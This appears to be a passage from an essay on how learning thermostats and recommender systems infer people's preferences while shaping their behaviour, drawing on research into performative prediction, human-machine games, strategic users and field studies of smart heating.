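More than one forecast may be correct. If the man comes home whenever the house is due to be warm, as long as that is between six and eight, every forecast in that range comes true. The system could settle on six or on eight and be right every day, although he might much prefer one to the other.

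### Stable points and best points

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two places where a system might end up. Let φ (phi) be the system's model, and D(φ) the data that people produce while the system uses it. L(φ, D) is the model's average error on data D. Then:

A stable point φₛ is the φ that minimises L(φ, D(φₛ))

A best point φ_b is the φ that minimises L(φ, D(φ))

At a stable point, the system's model is the most accurate one for the data people produce in response to it. Retraining on those data gives the same model, so the system stops changing. The system is at a best point when its error after people respond is as low as possible. Getting there may require giving up some accuracy on the current data for a model that leads people to behave more predictably.

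Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits a system that forecasts whether someone will be at home. Without a forecast, this person is at home on 70% of weekday evenings and 30% of weekend evenings. The forecast influences them a little. For every 10 percentage points the forecast is above 50%, they are at home 2 points more often, and for every 10 points below, 2 points less often. The weekday figures are as follows, and the weekend figures mirror them.

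| | Forecast | Evenings at home | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Best point | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

At the stable point, the forecast is exactly right. At the best point, it is 7 points too high, but the average error is lower because the exaggerated forecast has made the person's evenings more regular. A system that minimised the error measured after people respond would therefore exaggerate its forecasts.

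Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model to what people do now, and steering moves people towards behaviour that suits the model. "Best" here means only that the system's error is smallest, so the person in the example may gain nothing from their more regular evenings. The objection to Mozer's view applies to both points.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a system collects at a stable point never contradict its model. A designer who checked the 75% forecast against the record would find that it matched exactly, and would have no reason to suspect that the person used to be at home on 70% of weekdays.

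### When retraining settles down

Designers usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining the model on new data at intervals. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ / β

The number ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people respond. It is the furthest the data can move for each unit of change in the model. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best fit. β (beta) measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error, and has a different meaning in the noisy-choice model. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

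The condition fails if people react too strongly. Suppose someone goes out whenever the forecast gives at least an even chance that they will be at home, and otherwise stays in. When the system forecasts that they will be at home, they go out, and when it retrains and forecasts that they will be out, they stay in. The forecast alternates for ever, and no stable point exists. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the error lacks the required curvature or smoothness. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses the same convergence condition.

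How often to retrain depends on how strongly people respond. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, updating the model after every observation works well when the response is weak, but when it is strong, a system reaches the stable point faster if it collects more data between updates. A thermostat might therefore do better to revise its schedule monthly than daily if its owner reacts to every change.

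The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when it is used or what came before. Nest owners watched the thermostat closely in the first weeks and hardly at all a year later, so an identical schedule would have drawn different responses at those two times. Later work that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review relaxes the assumption, for example by letting people lose trust in a system after it makes inaccurate predictions. The test in the original paper used real credit records but assumed a rule for how applicants would respond, so it is not evidence about how people actually respond.

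### How accommodation enlarges a small error

A system can settle quickly at a point that is consistent with its own records but far from what the person wants. Suppose someone's ideal temperature is 21 degrees Celsius, but they partly adapt to the system, choosing a weighted average of their ideal and the system's setting, with weight w on the setting. To save energy, the system then sets the temperature half a degree below their choice.

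Choice = (1 − w) × 21 + w × setting

Next setting = choice − 0.5

If w = 0.5 and the system starts at 21, the person chooses 21, and the system takes off half a degree and sets 20.5. The person then chooses 20.75, halfway between 20.5 and their ideal of 21, and the system sets 20.25. The next choice is 20.625 and the next setting 20.125. The setting approaches 20, where the person chooses 20.5 and the system sets 20 again.

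To find the resting point for any w, put the same setting on both sides and solve:

Resting setting = 21 − 0.5 / (1 − w)

| Weight on the system (w) | Resting setting | Person's choice there | Choice minus setting | Ideal minus setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 18.5 | 19 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The system's setting is half a degree below the person's choice in every row. A designer who judged the system by this gap would rate all four households equally, although the room is half a degree from the ideal in one and five degrees from it in another. If the system took each choice as the person's preference, it would infer that someone with w = 0.8 likes 19 degrees, when their ideal is still 21.

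Going along with the system multiplies an existing error by 1/(1 − w), so half a degree becomes 2.5 degrees when w is 0.8. It does not create the error, because without the half-degree saving the setting would settle at 21 for any w below 1. A bias that looks harmless in a trial with people who always insist on what they want could therefore be serious among people who go along with the system.

If the system's error is the squared gap between its setting and its target, γ and β are equal and ε is w, so the convergence condition becomes w < 1. At w = 1, the person chooses whatever the system has set, and the temperature falls by half a degree each round and never settles. When w is just below 1, the temperature settles slowly. With w = 0.8, the setting is still about a quarter of a degree above its resting point after ten rounds.

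Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best points are close together when people respond only weakly to the system. That result does not protect this person, because it concerns the system's own measure of error. The system meets its target exactly at 18.5 degrees, so the stable point is also a best point by that measure.

The example assumes that w stays the same as the room gets colder, but someone who goes along with 20 degrees may well refuse 16. It also assumes that the person's ideal temperature is known, which it would not be in a real house.

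### Games with assigned preferences

Researchers can get round that difficulty by telling people what to want. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three online experiments, each with 20 different people. Participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar represented a cost that depended on the cursor's position, h, and on another number, m. A machine chose m, which participants could not see, and it had a cost of its own to reduce:

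Person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

Machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The person's cost is lowest, at zero, when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7. The machine's cost is lowest when h and m are both 0. Neither side can reach its lowest cost alone, because each controls only one of the two numbers.

Game theory offers several predictions about where such a pair will settle. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own action while the other's stays the same. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads by choosing the action that will be best for it once the other has responded. The second experiment involved a less familiar idea, the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side acts on a correct belief about how the other reacts to it. The formulas give these costs:

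| Outcome | Person's action (h) | Machine's action (m) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The machine's best reply is always to copy the person, setting m equal to h. In the first experiment, the machine closed a fixed share of the gap between m and h at every update. The 40-second trials covered seven shares, from none of the gap to all of it. When the machine closed none of the gap, it stayed at −0.2, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. As the share increased, they moved towards the Stackelberg equilibrium, and they settled near it when the machine copied them instantly. Moving from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium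 nearly halves the person's cost and leaves the machine's unchanged.

The machine's speed matters because it affects what the person sees after moving. Suppose both sides are at −0.2 and the person moves to 0.2. Before the machine reacts, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.224. Once it catches up, the cost falls to 0.080. With an instant machine, the person sees only the improvement, so naive behaviour is enough to find the better position just by watching the bar. With a slow machine, naive behaviour is not enough, because the person has to put up with a taller bar first, as the owner in the jumper put up with a cold evening for the sake of the next five.

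In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to it. It ran trials in pairs, shifting its own response by a constant amount in the second trial, and measured how far the person moved as a result. It then chose the best response to a person who reacted that way, and repeated the process ten times. People's behaviour moved towards the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, which is better for the person and worse for the machine. Estimating people's reactions therefore left the machine worse off than simply copying them would have. The change in how the two sides responded to each other was statistically significant, but the change in their final actions was not.

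In the third experiment, the outcome favoured the machine. The machine set m to a multiple of h, tried two slightly different multiples in each pair of trials, and moved towards the one that gave it the lower cost. The multiple started at 1, so that the machine copied the person exactly, and gradually fell. In theory it should stop at 5/11. There, the person's gain from the machine's reaction to a small move exactly cancels the direct cost of the move, so their best position is 0, which is also the best position for the machine.

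People did move towards 0, and by the end the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible. The multiples it had reached did differ significantly from 5/11, so the theory predicted the outcome better than it predicted the multiples. The person's predicted cost is 20% higher than with a machine that copies them, although a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium. Chasnov and colleagues point out that people were choosing the best action available to them throughout, but the machine had changed which action was best.

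The machine needed only its own costs and the person's movements, and never estimated what the person wanted. The researchers gave everyone the same costs, yet the predicted resting positions are −0.2, 0.2, 0.276 and 0, depending on how the machine behaves. None of these is 0.1, the person's position in their ideal outcome. A system that tried to infer preferences from these movements, using a human model that left out the machine's behaviour, would infer four different preferences from people who all had the same one.

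### Later experiments

In the first experiment, the slowest machine did not adapt at all, so the clearest contrast was between no adaptation and instant adaptation. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about slow adaptation in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. They tested four versions of the game with 30 people each, and in every version the person, the machine or both had two numbers to control. People settled near the Nash equilibrium when the machine closed a thousandth of the gap at each update, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium when it closed a tenth. This replicates the main result of the first experiment, but it comes from the same laboratory, and the study did not repeat the experiments in which the machine adjusted its policy.

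Isa and colleagues also varied what people could see. Three of the versions showed only the person's current cost, as a circle that grew or shrank. The fourth showed a small map of the costs around the cursor, and people who had the map settled closer to the Nash equilibrium. The map was accurate only while the machine stayed still, so it drew people towards positions that looked better immediately, and at a moderate speed of adaptation their costs rose. A thermostat's display could have a similar effect if it showed how a change would affect the room tonight but not how it would affect next week's schedule.

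*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) comes closer to preference learning, because its robot estimates the person's costs while helping them to move their wrist. Twenty people each completed five two-minute trials with the robot's help. In a typical participant's trials, the estimates rose and then levelled off after about 20 seconds, at what the paper calls an "apparent Nash equilibrium". An estimate that levels off is not necessarily right, as the example of the person with w = 0.8 shows. The participants had their own costs rather than assigned ones, so there were no known values to check the estimates against.

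### From the cursor to the thermostat

Because the costs in these experiments are assigned, the right answer is known. When Chasnov and colleagues report that a machine gained while the person lost, they can calculate the loss. Nobody can do that for Mozer's house, because nobody knows how much his evenings elsewhere were worth to him. The experiments show that a machine with no model of what people want can steer them even when they respond sensibly, and that its speed and strategy affect where they settle. They don't show how often this happens in homes or how much people lose when it does.

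Several features of the task made participants easier to steer than a household would be. They controlled one number, watched a bar that updated constantly, and could not switch the machine off. They had been given their goal a few minutes earlier and had no reason to question it. In a home, people can disable the learning, as P4 did, or ignore the system, as most of the occupants in Kruusimagi's study did. They may also disagree with each other about what the cost is.

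The difference in speed is harder to interpret. A thermostat that revises its schedule over several days resembles the slow machine, because turning the dial warms the room tonight but changes the schedule only later. This suggests that most owners will act naively, although they have weeks to notice the connection, whereas the participants had less than a minute in each trial. P17 worked out roughly how his Nest learned by looking at the schedule after the first week.

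Slowness also limits the thermostat. The machine in the third experiment needed 20 trials of 20 seconds each to find its optimum. A thermostat that tried one policy a night would need nearly three weeks for as many trials. In that time the weather might change or a guest might arrive, so the thermostat could easily mistake the effect of a warm spell for the effect of its policy. A manufacturer could avoid the wait by comparing policies across thousands of homes on the same night. The manufacturer would then find the policy that worked best for the company on average, without learning what any one household wanted.

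## How to keep inferred preferences valid

A thermostat manufacturer with records from thousands of homes might predict nearly every change customers make to the temperature setting and still be wrong about what they want. Accurate predictions are enough to forecast next week's gas use under the present software, but not to decide how to change the software or to say what people like.

### Three standards

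Suppose a thermostat saves energy by heating a woman's living room to two degrees Celsius below the temperature she sets. She has noticed this, so she sets 23 degrees when she wants 21. The thermostat doesn't account for this compensation, so it infers that she prefers 23.

One standard of validity is whether an inference predicts behaviour under the present system. This one does, because she sets 23 every evening.

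A stricter standard for an inferred preference is whether it predicts behaviour under a different system. Suppose a thermostat saves energy by heating a room to two degrees below its setting. A user who wants 21 degrees sets it to 23, and the thermostat infers that she prefers 23. If an update removes the saving, the thermostat will heat the room to 23 and predict that she will leave the setting there. Once she notices the change, she will turn it down to 21.

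The strictest standard is that the inference should match what the person would endorse on reflection. Say that in October, after reading her gas bill, the woman decided she should spend the winter at 20 degrees with a blanket. She would still say so on a quiet Sunday, but on weekday evenings she comes in cold and wants 21. An inference of 21, with an allowance for the saving, would predict her behaviour under both versions of the software, but she would still reject it. Her Sunday judgement could also be wrong, since it is easy to choose 20 when she isn't cold.

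A company can check the first standard from its own logs. To check the second, it has to change the system or find people whose behaviour the system hasn't shaped. Nest Labs tried to find such people when it tested its new algorithm on the thermostat dial turns of owners who had switched the old one off. To check the third, a company has to ask people and decide which of their answers to trust.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

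Watching people more closely will not by itself meet the third standard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which is what they want, and a planner p, which is how they turn what they want into action, including all their biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy π, meaning what they do in every situation:

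π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the system already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn from observation. It still cannot work out R, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same policy. Here are four explanations of the woman's behaviour:

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What she sets |
|---|---|---|
| A setting of 23 | She takes the best action | 23 |
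| Any setting but 23 | She takes the worst action | 23 |
| Nothing in particular | She sets 23 regardless | 23 |
| A room at 21 degrees | She adds two degrees to offset the saving | 23 |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation, does not favour a reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. The first three rows of the table add almost nothing to the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A reasonable explanation is longer, they argue, because it has to separate the person's preferences from their biases.

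Even if a system found the reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour, another explanation of about the same length would fit that behaviour too. In this second explanation, the person wants the exact opposite and is as bad at getting it as they were good at getting what they wanted in the first. If nothing is known about the planner, which is how the person turns preferences into actions, then whatever the system does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible.

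The paper concedes that the argument has a technical weakness, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation takes a single character, but they would already have to know which explanation was reasonable.

In practice, researchers do infer preferences from imperfect behaviour. Some models estimate a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, along with the preference. These models work because their designers decided beforehand which patterns would count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions. They accept that systems need these assumptions but argue that they can't come from the observations. They add that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions.

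Asking the woman what she wants doesn't avoid the problem completely, because her answer is also behaviour. A system that takes her answer at face value relies on people mostly meaning what they say and knowing what they like. That is a modest assumption, and far safer than assuming everyone who sets 23 likes 23.

The stranger explanations matter little for a thermostat, because designers can safely assume that people don't set the dial to make themselves as uncomfortable as possible. Designers can also distinguish the explanation in the first row of the table from the one in the fourth by removing the two-degree saving and seeing what she does. But they can't learn from such an experiment whether to give her the 20 degrees she chose on Sunday or the 21 she wants on Tuesday.

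### When a company changes its algorithm

Data can also fail the second standard, and a company may get no warning. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe the game that the music-player experiment was later based on. The platform first commits to an algorithm and a set of user models, which are the kinds of user it can recognise. The user, who knows both, then decides how to respond to each item. The platform updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and settles on the models that best fit the user's behaviour.

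A strategic user predicts what the platform will eventually infer from their behaviour, and chooses the behaviour that maximises the value of the resulting recommendations minus the effort of acting unnaturally.

The paper's main example is a film service that classifies users as horror fans, comedy fans or people who like both. Suppose the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and one user likes eight of the horror films and six of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service shows her all 20 films and she clicks on 70% of them. If she ignores the comedies, it classifies her as a horror fan and shows her only horror, and she clicks on 80%. She therefore ignores the comedies, and the service also gains because its goal is to get clicks.

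Now the service considers removing violent films. This would take out seven of the horror films she likes and the four comedies she dislikes, leaving three horror films, one of which she likes, and six comedies, all of which she likes. She has clicked on one of those horror films and none of the comedies, so the service predicts that she will click on at most a third of what it shows her. It would therefore reject the change, even though it would suit them both. She would start clicking on comedies, the service would then show her nothing else, and she would click on all of them.

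Showing her an occasional comedy at random would not have prevented the mistake, because she would have ignored that too. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that the error can be large even if the platform sometimes shows every item, has user models fine enough to describe almost any behaviour, and makes only a tiny change to its algorithm:

Error ≥ √(ζ² − 4(b − a)) − ε

Here ζ (zeta) is the largest gap between the payoffs that any two user models would predict under the new algorithm, a and b are lower and upper limits on how much the platform's payoff varies, and ε can be arbitrarily small. If a and b are nearly equal, the error is close to ζ, so the prediction is almost as wrong as it could be. With naive users, the error shrinks towards zero as the user models become finer, provided that the new algorithm treats similar users similarly. Strategic users differ because a slight change in the algorithm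 can move their best plan from one extreme to another, such as from horror to comedy.

The proof shows that the prediction fails this badly for some possible user, not for most users. It also assumes that users know the algorithm exactly. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect imperfect knowledge to make matters worse, but it could also help. For example, a household that never notices a small update will not respond to it, so its old data will remain a good guide.

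A richer set of user models can also make things worse. Suppose the film service adds a fourth kind of user, the horror fan who is losing interest, and sends such people documentaries to win them back. The woman ignores two horror films and every comedy, so the new model fits her better than "horror fan" did. She dislikes documentaries, so to avoid them she goes back to clicking on everything she likes, and her clicks fall from 80% to 70%. The general proof covers cases in which a richer set would never have hurt the platform if users had kept behaving as before. The loss occurs because users change their behaviour when the better-fitting model removes the misreading they relied on.

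A platform might look instead for a signal that users don't think to control. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give the example of a social network that stops relying on likes and measures how long people pause over each post. This works until people find out. They then start to manage their scrolling and have another reason to distrust the company.

Strategic behaviour can especially harm people with unusual tastes. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a service that first learns people's tastes from their choices and then makes recommendations. In this model, people exaggerate what sets them apart from other users. Those with minority tastes may avoid popular things they would enjoy, for fear that the service will classify them as mainstream users and recommend only popular things. Someone who loves both Georgian folk songs and ABBA would skip ABBA. One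 remedy the paper proposes is to tell users that the service will not learn from choices almost everybody makes.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry propose removing users' reason to behave strategically. They call a platform trustworthy if users gain nothing by strategising and naive users still do reasonably well. The second condition is necessary because a strategyproof system can still be useless. For example, a service that recommends only videos everyone hates gives nobody a reason to strategise. They argue for letting people choose between several algorithms and giving them better ways to comment on the results, but do not test either measure.

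### Marking exceptions

P16's Nest learned the temperature he had chosen for his pregnant daughter, and he needed a way to tell it to ignore that week. Yang and Newman call this exception flagging. The thermostat keeps learning from ordinary adjustments, and the owner does something extra only when a change should not count. Yang and Newman thought owners would be less willing to sit through a special training period or regularly review what the thermostat had learned than to flag exceptions, because a thermostat isn't important enough to them.

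They also noted that people may not know a change is exceptional when they make it. Saying so afterwards would be easier, but then the thermostat has to prompt them at a good moment.

A field study in the UK included a simple version of the idea. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, gave 30 households a thermostat that responded to changing energy prices. The price changed every half-hour, between 5 and 35 pence. Each household had a budget of £100 for four weeks' heating and kept what it didn't spend. The researchers gave ten households each of three designs:

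- With the manual design, people used four sliders to choose a temperature for each price level.
- With the direct learning design, each press of the plus or minus button was evidence about the person's preference. The thermostat updated its estimate and heated to that, so it could take several presses to move the setting half a degree.
- With the indirect learning design, the thermostat obeyed the person for an hour, learned from the setting, and then returned to its own estimate.

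All three designs had a boost button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the thermostat learned. The designers meant it for exceptions, and many people used it that way, for example on unusually cold mornings. Households with the direct design pressed it about 7 times on average during the study, and those with the indirect design about 14 times.

Some people also pressed the button because energy was cheap. "I liked when it said £0.05," one woman said, explaining that she would boost the heating then. A learning thermostat in this study was supposed to learn how she responded to low prices, but the button would have kept that response out of the record. The button also didn't help anyone who wanted a temporary reduction in heating, or an exception that lasted as long as a guest's visit.

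Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs in how people used them, what temperatures they chose or how much they saved. With ten households per design and very large differences between households, the study could have missed a substantial effect. Every group also had a boost button, so the study can't show whether the button made the inferences more accurate.

The direct design has a flaw that a larger study might have exposed. Someone who wants 21 degrees will keep pressing until the display reads 21, and the number of presses this takes depends on the thermostat's existing estimate of their preference. The thermostat would then count presses caused by its own estimate as evidence of what the person wants. These households also adjusted the sliders on the settings page about once for every two ordinary temperature changes, which erased everything the thermostat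 had learned.

People sometimes mark exceptions without being asked. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry mention that some YouTube users keep two accounts for different moods. In the Ecobee records from California, Peffer and co-authors counted 514 schedule names that households had created. A name such as "Guests" would explain a week of unusual temperatures better than sensor data could. But most households kept the three default schedules, so a system that depended on custom names would learn little about those households.

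### Explaining the system in passing

Exception flags help only if people know that the system is learning. Yang and Newman found that Nest owners rarely tried to understand the device unless something went wrong, so they proposed "incidental intelligibility", which means attaching small explanations to things people are already doing.

The UK thermostats did this with a button labelled "Save & Learn". Most users who had an opinion about the learning understood that the thermostat was connecting their settings with the price, but others believed it was learning the times and days when they changed the temperature. Three said they had never thought about it. The mistake was more common with the indirect design, where two computer science PhD students made it. An antiques dealer with the direct design described the learning correctly. People seem to have understood from the label that the thermostat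 was learning, but not always what it was learning.

A later study tried fuller explanations. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users subjected to AI cyberattacks*, put a smart radiator valve in one room of each of ten English homes for seven weeks. The valve's software, called Squid, used a deliberately simple human model:

Setting = preferred temperature if energy were free + price sensitivity × price

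A new user started with a preferred temperature of 22 degrees and a price sensitivity of −0.245 degrees per penny, which gives about 19 degrees at the study's average price of 12.5 pence. Each adjustment changed both numbers. Separate models covered nights, mornings, weekday daytimes, evenings and weekends, and users could look at charts of what each had learned.

Few participants used the detailed charts often. When they ranked six parts of the software from 1 (least used) to 6 (most used), the charts averaged 1.5. Kevin (the names are pseudonyms) said he didn't want to know how the software worked as long as he was comfortable. Some people who understood the learning in theory forgot about it in practice. "I haven't really thought about that," said Carrie. Squid's button was labelled only "Save", and McAreavey and colleagues suspect that the older label, "Save & Learn", would have reminded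 them.

The explanations did give people a chance to disagree. Simone, who said she always chose 19, asked how Squid could predict what she would want if energy were free. Squid had extended a straight line to a price of zero, which never occurred during the study, so it had no data to support the prediction. Ender rejected a low estimate of his price sensitivity because he was always looking for offers and promotions. He may watch his spending less closely when he is cold than when he is shopping, in which case his description and the model's estimate could both be right. The chart gave him a reason to object, but it could not show whether his heating should follow his description or the estimate.

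In the last four weeks, the researchers fed the software false data. In one kind of attack, they entered 40 adjustments within 20 minutes, alternating between 7.5 and 10 degrees. In another, they spread the same adjustments over an hour and hid them from the user's log. In a third, they tripled the energy price for five hours, which lowered the settings without changing what the model had learned. Each household faced each kind of attack twice. The participants knew that attacks were coming, had been trained to spot them, and could earn £10 for each one they diagnosed.

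Under Squid's published formulas, forty of these adjustments at 12.5 pence would lower a new model's setting from 19 degrees to 9. The owner would then have to set 19 about 370 times at the same price to bring it back up to 18. Households made an average of 31 adjustments in the first three weeks. The model recovers slowly because it treats all its data as evidence of one fixed preference, so honest adjustments have to outweigh the false ones.

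People's practical remedy was to erase the model and start again. Resets of a single model rose from an average of 0.7 per household before the attacks began to 6.1 afterwards. To find out what had happened, people relied mainly on the plain event log and the summary page, and still made little use of the detailed charts. They found the false prices hardest to detect.

A visible log and a reset button are therefore worth having, and they require nothing of the user until something goes wrong. But a reset button only helps users who notice the mistake, and the training and payments probably made these households more vigilant than most.

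Telling users how a system learns from them can also change the behaviour the explanation is meant to clarify. In the music-player experiment, people who heard that ratings mattered gave more of them. A company that starts explaining this to its users should expect their behaviour to change, and should not combine data from before and after the explanation as though they came from the same system.

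### Suggesting instead of acting

A system that is unsure what a person wants can make a proposal and wait. In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues studied this approach with ThermoCoach in the summer of 2014. ThermoCoach used sensors to find out when a house was usually empty, then emailed the owners their current schedule and three alternatives, from "High Comfort" to "Super Energy Saver", with an estimate of what each would save. The owners could activate one with a click, edit it first, or do nothing.

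The researchers interviewed 36 households, all with Nest thermostats. One group programmed the Nest by hand, another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and the third programmed it by hand and received ThermoCoach's suggestions by email. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the manual group and 12.4% more than the group with Nest's automation. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule. Fifteen homes in the study had been keeping one temperature all day. All six that received suggestions began to let the house get warmer at certain times, and none of the other nine did.

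These are good results for a single email, although the groups were small and most of the households had someone with a postgraduate degree. But they are evidence about energy use, and only indirectly about preferences. Every alternative on the menu used less energy than the owner's current schedule, so owners could not use it to ask for a cooler house in July, and picking the mildest of the three options showed only which one they minded least.

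The refusals provided information that silence rarely does. Emma rejected the suggestions because they made the bedroom warmer at night and she was already having hot flushes. Laura, who kept rabbits, thought 87 degrees Fahrenheit (31 Celsius) was far too hot for the house when no people were home. ThermoCoach's suggestions were based on the assumption that a house without people in it didn't need to be kept cool. An automatic system with the same assumption might have let the rabbits overheat before anyone corrected it.

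Acceptance was harder to interpret. Liz activated a schedule and said it worked well. In her final interview she discovered that it let the house reach 83 degrees Fahrenheit (28 Celsius), and remembered that she had kept turning the thermostat down when she saw that number, without realising that the schedule was the cause. Another household chose the most economical schedule, but an error prevented it from taking effect, and they didn't notice until the study ended. A system that counted a click as lasting approval would have been wrong about Liz, and would have had no valid evidence about the other household's comfort under the schedule they chose.

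Nest's own products have moved partly in this direction. The 2014 redesign of Auto-Schedule made the thermostat more responsive to owners who corrected it. But it still treated a lack of corrections as satisfaction, so it was no better at inferring the preferences of owners who put up with settings they disliked. With the current Smart Schedule, owners can choose to approve each change before it takes effect.

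That choice resembles the menu of algorithms that Cen, Ilyas and Mądry recommend. With approvals switched on, an owner can turn up the heat for one evening knowing that the schedule won't change unless they agree, so they have less reason to put on a jumper and leave the heating alone. The drawback is that they have a stream of proposals to read. An owner who ignores them all will end up with an out-of-date schedule, but the system will at least record that they gave no answer.

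### Asking why

Liz also suggested that ThermoCoach detect when she kept overriding its schedule, tell her so, and offer something more comfortable. This would have separated her approval of the plan from her dislike of the heat, which were mixed together in her clicks.

Asking users about their motives can provide information that their thermostat settings don't, as Pathak and colleagues' phone surveys did. If the thermostat had prompted P16 to say why he turned the temperature down, a one-word answer could have revealed that the reason involved his daughter.

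Asking users about their choices is difficult because they stop answering. In the British trial of automated room heaters, the occupants ignored nearly all the notifications. At the rate the Californian households overrode their schedules, a thermostat that asked about every override would ask roughly 50 questions a month. It would do better to ask only when the answer could change what it does, such as after the third similar override in a row, when it has to decide whether the change is a new routine or a long exception. It could then offer three buttons labelled "from now on", "just this week" and "someone else is here".

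None of these studies tested whether the answers improve what a system learns. People may press whichever button dismisses the question, and they may not know why they feel cold. The answers would still bring a system closer to the third standard than overrides alone, because they let people say that an action doesn't reflect what they want in general.

### Varying what the system learns from

Even a system that asks good questions misses some distortions, because people who stay silent to protect their schedule give it nothing to ask about. A designer can measure these distortions by changing the learning rule at random and telling people about each change.

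Suppose a thermostat displays "Not learning tonight" on randomly chosen evenings and does not learn from what people do on them. The room is at 18 degrees at seven o'clock in both conditions. People turn the dial up on 30% of ordinary evenings and 45% of evenings without learning. If they believe the message, the difference directly measures how often the learning stops them from turning it up. Out of every 100 ordinary evenings, 70 pass without an adjustment, and on 15 of those somebody would have liked more heat. The system should therefore treat about a fifth of those 70 evenings as evidence of discomfort.

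This differs from varying the temperature, as Mozer's house did with its lights and the Ottawa controller did with its offices. Random temperatures show how people respond to a colder room under the present learning rule, but not how they would respond under another one. Showing the film-lover a few random comedies would not have helped for the same reason.

The best evidence for the method is the music-player experiment, which varied only what people were told about the algorithm but lasted just ten minutes per person. The UK thermostat study varied the learning rule between homes for a month, but the controls changed with it, so either could have caused a difference in behaviour.

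Telling users that the thermostat will not learn on certain evenings requires almost nothing of them beyond reading a message. The company loses some data, since the system learns nothing on those evenings. The method also depends on users believing the message. If they suspect that the thermostat is learning anyway, they will behave as usual, and the designer will wrongly conclude that the learning had not been affecting their behaviour.

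### Modelling the person as a learner

The most ambitious repair is to include the person's own learning in the human model. For the woman whose thermostat takes off two degrees, a simple version would be:

Setting = θ + k × saving

Her ideal temperature is θ, and k is the share of the saving she has learned to offset. If the saving is two degrees and she sets the temperature to 23, she may have an ideal of 21 and offset all of the saving (k = 1), have an ideal of 23 and offset none of it (k = 0), or fall anywhere in between.

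The manufacturer can tell these possibilities apart by changing the saving. If it reduces the saving to one degree and she moves to 22, then k is 1 and her ideal is 21. But she may take three weeks to notice the change and keep setting 23 until then. A designer who looks at the data too soon will wrongly conclude that k is 0 and her ideal is 23. The model also has to describe how quickly she learns, which is likely to differ between a new owner who checks the app every day and an owner who hasn't looked at it for a year.

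Each addition to the model adds another possible explanation for the same record, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Designers can restrict the model with assumptions, for example that people offset between none and all of the saving, but they then depend on those assumptions being true. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry doubt that, except in simple settings, platforms can model users' motives well enough to predict how users would respond to any new algorithm. The approach may work better for heating one room, which is simpler than filling a social media feed.

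Tests with people have so far given mixed results. Milli and Dragan's teaching robot did no better with real teachers than their literal one. The Minecraft assistant of 2025 helped real players, but its model leaves out what players learn from the assistant's behaviour. The 2026 wrist-training robot estimates a person's costs while both sides adapt, but it helped each participant for only ten minutes. The 2026 work on provably optimal assistance is theoretical. None of these studies followed people for the weeks or months that Nest owners took to form a theory of their thermostat, act on it, and lose interest.
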